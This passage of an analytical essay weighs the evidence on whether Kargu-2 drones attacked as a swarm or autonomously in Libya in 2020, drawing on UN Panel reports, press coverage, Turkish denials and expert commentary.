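The Panel had not said how many drones were involved, but in July 2021 the Washington Post did. De Vynck (2021), in *The U.S. says humans will always be in control of AI weapons*, began by asking readers to picture "dozens of small drones" that choose their own targets and dive at trucks and soldiers. He then called it "a real scene that played out last spring". This opening doesn't use the word "swarm" or imply that the drones were exchanging data, but most people would call what he described a swarm. His description is probably closer to the popular idea of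 the Libyan attack than anything Dettmer wrote.

### Reprints, later versions and corrections

Other outlets republished Dettmer's Voice of America story. The Observer, a Ugandan newspaper, kept the account of the swarm attacks but ran it without the first sentence, in which experts were still assessing what had happened. The news aggregator Webjosh republished the full text, and its copy was still online in 2026.

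Later writers have generally not repeated the claim, though they still tend to mention swarms alongside the Kargu-2. *Libyan attack may have introduced AI-powered weapons to Africa's battlefields* (2022), published in US Africa Command's military magazine ADF, describes "a self-directed drone" among the pursuers of Haftar's men. (It attributes the launch to the Government of National Unity, which did not exist until 2021.) The article discusses swarm attacks later, when it compares the Kargu-2 to South Africa's N-Raven drones and explains that both can share information and converge on one target. It does not say that a swarm attacked in Libya, though a hurried reader could take it that way.

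The same is true of *The AI Risk Spectrum* in 2025. Just after its misdated account of Libya, the paper mentions Israel's "AI-guided drone swarm attacks in Gaza" in the same sentence as the Kargu-2's ability to find and attack people by itself. The swarm in that sentence is Israel's, as it was in the New Scientist report that prompted REA's note, but someone summarising the passage from memory might easily attribute it to Turkey.

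The corrections that appeared were about autonomy. The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?* questioned whether the drones had acted without human control, but it came out on 3 June, four days before Dettmer's story. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reported STM's denial, which also concerned autonomous attacks. Neither the Observer's copy of the Voice of America story nor Webjosh's carries a correction about the swarm.

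## Is there other evidence of a swarm or an autonomous attack?

Turkish military sources have given clearer evidence than the Panel did that Kargu-2s were used in Libya. In June 2021, they confirmed to Al-Monitor that the drones had been used there multiple times, but denied that artificial intelligence had selected the targets. They said the drones flew themselves to the target area, and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike.

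The sources were anonymous, so we have to judge them mainly by their interests. Their admission that the drones had been in action is believable because it was awkward for Turkey, which had breached the arms embargo by sending them to Libya. Denying autonomy suited Turkey, so the denial needs more support. The sources did not describe a swarm either. The "operators" they mentioned sound like soldiers flying one drone each, although a single operator can also order a linked group to dive, as in STM's test of January 2026.

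### The Panel's later reports

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya listed the Kargu-2 in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2022), in an annex of weapons that reached Libya illegally after February 2011. The entry names Turkey as responsible and cites the 2021 report. The Panel put transfers it could not confirm in a separate table, including an Ababil-2 drone that it knew only from poor images, so it evidently still considered the Kargu-2's transfer proven. It classed the Kargu-2 as a "loitering munition" and did not mention autonomy.

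The arms embargo chapter of the Panel's report for March 2021 to April 2022 doesn't mention the Kargu-2. This omission is not a retraction, since the battle took place in 2020. But the Panel did go back to earlier years when it had new evidence. It added 26 previously unreported arms transfers and identified who was responsible for two that it had left unattributed in 2021.

The 2022 report also shows a weakness in the earlier investigation. On 21 September 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya met members of Haftar's army in Benghazi, which it called its first direct engagement with his forces since July 2015. The panel had therefore written paragraph 63 without direct engagement with the army that the drones attacked. Its confidential sources may have included individual fighters, but readers can't tell.

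The Panel's April 2026 report covers a later period, October 2024 to February 2026, according to Global Sanctions. Binnie's *Libyan factions building matching UAV bunkers* describes one of the report's findings, that underground drone facilities designed for Turkish-made Bayraktars are under construction at airbases on both sides of the country's divide. The article doesn't mention the Kargu-2.

### What would show a swarm?

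Wreckage could confirm that a Kargu-2 reached Libya, and a serial number might help to trace the shipment. Ten wrecks along one road would show that someone had used several drones, but they would look much the same whether ten soldiers had flown them or the drones had divided the targets among themselves. An investigator would need evidence from inside a drone, such as swarm software or a record of messages between drones. A drone that had failed to explode would therefore be far more useful than fragments.

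Video of several drones diving at different trucks at the same moment would be more suggestive of a swarm, but not conclusive, because crews can time an attack by counting down over the radio. Witnesses could say how many drones came and how close together they struck, but they couldn't observe the drones exchanging data. A recording of radio traffic between the drones would be much better evidence, if anyone had made one. The people who launched the drones would also know whether they were operating as a swarm.

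STM's later publicity is weak evidence against a swarm attack in Libya. In May 2026, STM called its attack at the EFES exercise the first live-ammunition swarm attack by drones of this kind "during a military exercise", which leaves open the possibility of an earlier one in a war. The company called the Kargu "combat-proven" in the same release, but for the swarm it cited only the exercise and its January tests near Ankara. A combat record would help STM sell the swarm, but the embargo gave the company a reason to keep quiet about Libya.

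*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) also discusses the Kargu-2 separately from swarms. It describes the Kargu-2 as a loitering munition deployed in Libya and names other aircraft, such as Shield AI's V-Bat, as candidates for large swarms. It relies on earlier publications, including Bode and Watts, for its account of the deployment, so it doesn't independently confirm it.

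New Scientist's report that Israel used a drone swarm in Gaza in May 2021 tells us little about Libya. If the report is right, an army was able to use a swarm in combat about a year after the Libyan attacks. But Israel's army used different drones, and according to STM, the Kargu swarm was unfinished in June 2020. Even a claim that the first swarm used in combat was in Gaza would not rule out an earlier one in Libya, because the people making the claim might not know about a secret attack.

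### Did the drones attack on their own?

Zachary Kallenborn and Jack McDonald disagreed about how much to infer from the Panel's wording. In the Verge article that Rešlová reprints, Kallenborn said the report "heavily implies" that machine-learning systems were used in the attack. He pointed out that the Kargu-2 seems to use AI to identify targets, which according to STM could include people. McDonald agreed that the drone could be used autonomously but added, "we don't necessarily know if it was."

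Kallenborn and McDonald disagreed less than this suggests. In remarks published by George Mason University, Kallenborn was more guarded, saying it was known only that the drone could attack people autonomously, not that it had. He also conceded that the incident was not a particularly clear example of an autonomous weapon in use. Both men therefore accepted that the drone could attack autonomously and that nobody had proved it did so in Libya. McDonald's caution fits the evidence better, because the Panel described how the weapons were programmed but did not report on any particular strike.

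Ulrike Franke, a senior policy fellow at the European Council on Foreign Relations, doubted that the story was important even if it was true. According to NPR, she said she was unsure why it had attracted so much attention, since armies had been using loitering munitions for "a while". She also questioned whether the autonomous weapon had caused any casualties.

Kallenborn's remarks to The Verge contain a reply to the first of these doubts. Older loitering munitions typically home in on radar signals, which a child walking down the street doesn't emit, but software that recognises people from camera images might mistake the child for a soldier. He cited a study in which changing a single pixel led a machine-vision system to a completely different conclusion. Nobody has established that Kargu-2s chose human targets from camera images, but if they did, the attack was new in an important way,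 even though the Harpy had been homing in on radars for decades.

The UNIDIR commentary takes a middle position, suggesting that the drones could probably pick out moving objects in video, and perhaps distinguish people from cars, but could not rank objectives or weigh the legality of an attack. If they merely locked on to targets and tracked them, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. People had still programmed them for the mission, which is a form of human control. On this view, even if we knew exactly what the drones had done, people would still disagree about whether to call it autonomous.

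### What STM and Turkish officials denied

STM's chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, gave his denial to Nikkei Asia, and EurAsian Times relayed it. He said that an attack depended on "a manual operator pressing a button" and could still be called off before the drone carried it out. He said the drone used autonomous technology only for "navigational purposes and differentiating humans, animals, vehicles". According to him, STM kept a person involved because the technology, though advancing fast, was "not there yet", and because the company thought that ethics required it.

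This is a significant concession, because software that can distinguish a person from an animal or a vehicle can already do much of what finding a target requires. The operator then has to approve the attack, and whether the drone waits for that approval depends largely on how it is programmed. The claim that STM had not yet achieved autonomous attack is also hard to reconcile with its earlier advertising of an autonomous mode.

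İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied the attack, though TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes him as saying, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field." He argued instead that Turkey's armed forces have clear rules for issuing the final order and never engage a target they can't identify with complete certainty.

The three Turkish accounts agree about the strike but not about everything else:

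| | Flying to the target area | Ordering the strike | Is an autonomous attack technically possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Güleryüz** | Autonomous | Operator | "Not there yet" |
| **Demir** | Under human control | Human gives the final order | Yes |
| **Al-Monitor's military sources** | Autonomous | Operators on the ground | The drone has an autonomous mode, but it was not allowed to choose targets |

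The difference over navigation may come only from loose wording or translation. The difference over capability matters more, because if Demir was right, only rules and settings prevented an autonomous attack. He was also vouching for the Turkish Armed Forces, but the Panel never said whether Turks or Libyans launched the drones. If a Libyan unit operated them, Turkish rules of engagement would be little reassurance.

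### Why onlookers could not tell

UNIDIR writes, "An autonomous drone looks just like a non-autonomous one." A fighter on the road would see a small quadcopter approach and dive in either case. Even in a manual attack, software guides the dive during the last few seconds, which a survivor would probably remember best.

Olivier Dujardin points out in his critique for Theatrum Belli that even a witness with radio-interception equipment would have had to know which frequencies the drone used, and finding those out takes prior intelligence work. He suspects that the Panel's experts extrapolated from STM's sales documents. That is plausible, since the Panel's phrases resemble STM's advertising, but he offers no direct evidence. His objection about frequencies wouldn't apply to a source from the drone's crew.

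Some of his other arguments are weaker. He writes that there is little point in using such a drone without a data link, yet he also explains that automating the attack protects the drone against jamming in the last seconds before impact. A drone that needed no link at all would have that protection for the whole flight. (He also has the Panel reporting that a drone killed someone on 27 March 2020, which it did not.)

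His description of a normal attack suggests how the Panel could have been partly right. If jamming cut the link after the operator had marked a truck on the screen and ordered the strike, the drone would still complete the dive. Someone who had seen this from the control unit could truthfully have told the experts that the Kargu-2 didn't need a data connection to attack. The experts might then have taken it for a weapon that finds its own targets. This is speculation, but it would reconcile the Panel's sentence about connectivity with the Turkish denials.

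Examining a drone after an attack can sometimes settle whether it was acting autonomously. On 6 July 2026, for example, a Russian drone heading for propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, hit a wall and killed three people. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) cites a New York Times report that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. According to *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026), Ukrainian officials recognised the drone as autonomous after recovering an Nvidia minicomputer from the debris. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) adds that the investigators found no antenna.

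The computer alone would be weak evidence, because a piloted drone can carry one to help it track a target. The missing antenna is much stronger evidence, because without a radio link nobody could have approved the target once the drone was in the air. This test doesn't work for a Kargu-2, which has an antenna in every mode because it is also built to be flown by radio. UNIDIR warned in 2021 that even inspecting a weapon's internal parts won't always reveal what it can do. For Libya, an investigator would need the settings or flight records of a particular drone, or a truthful account from the people who launched it.
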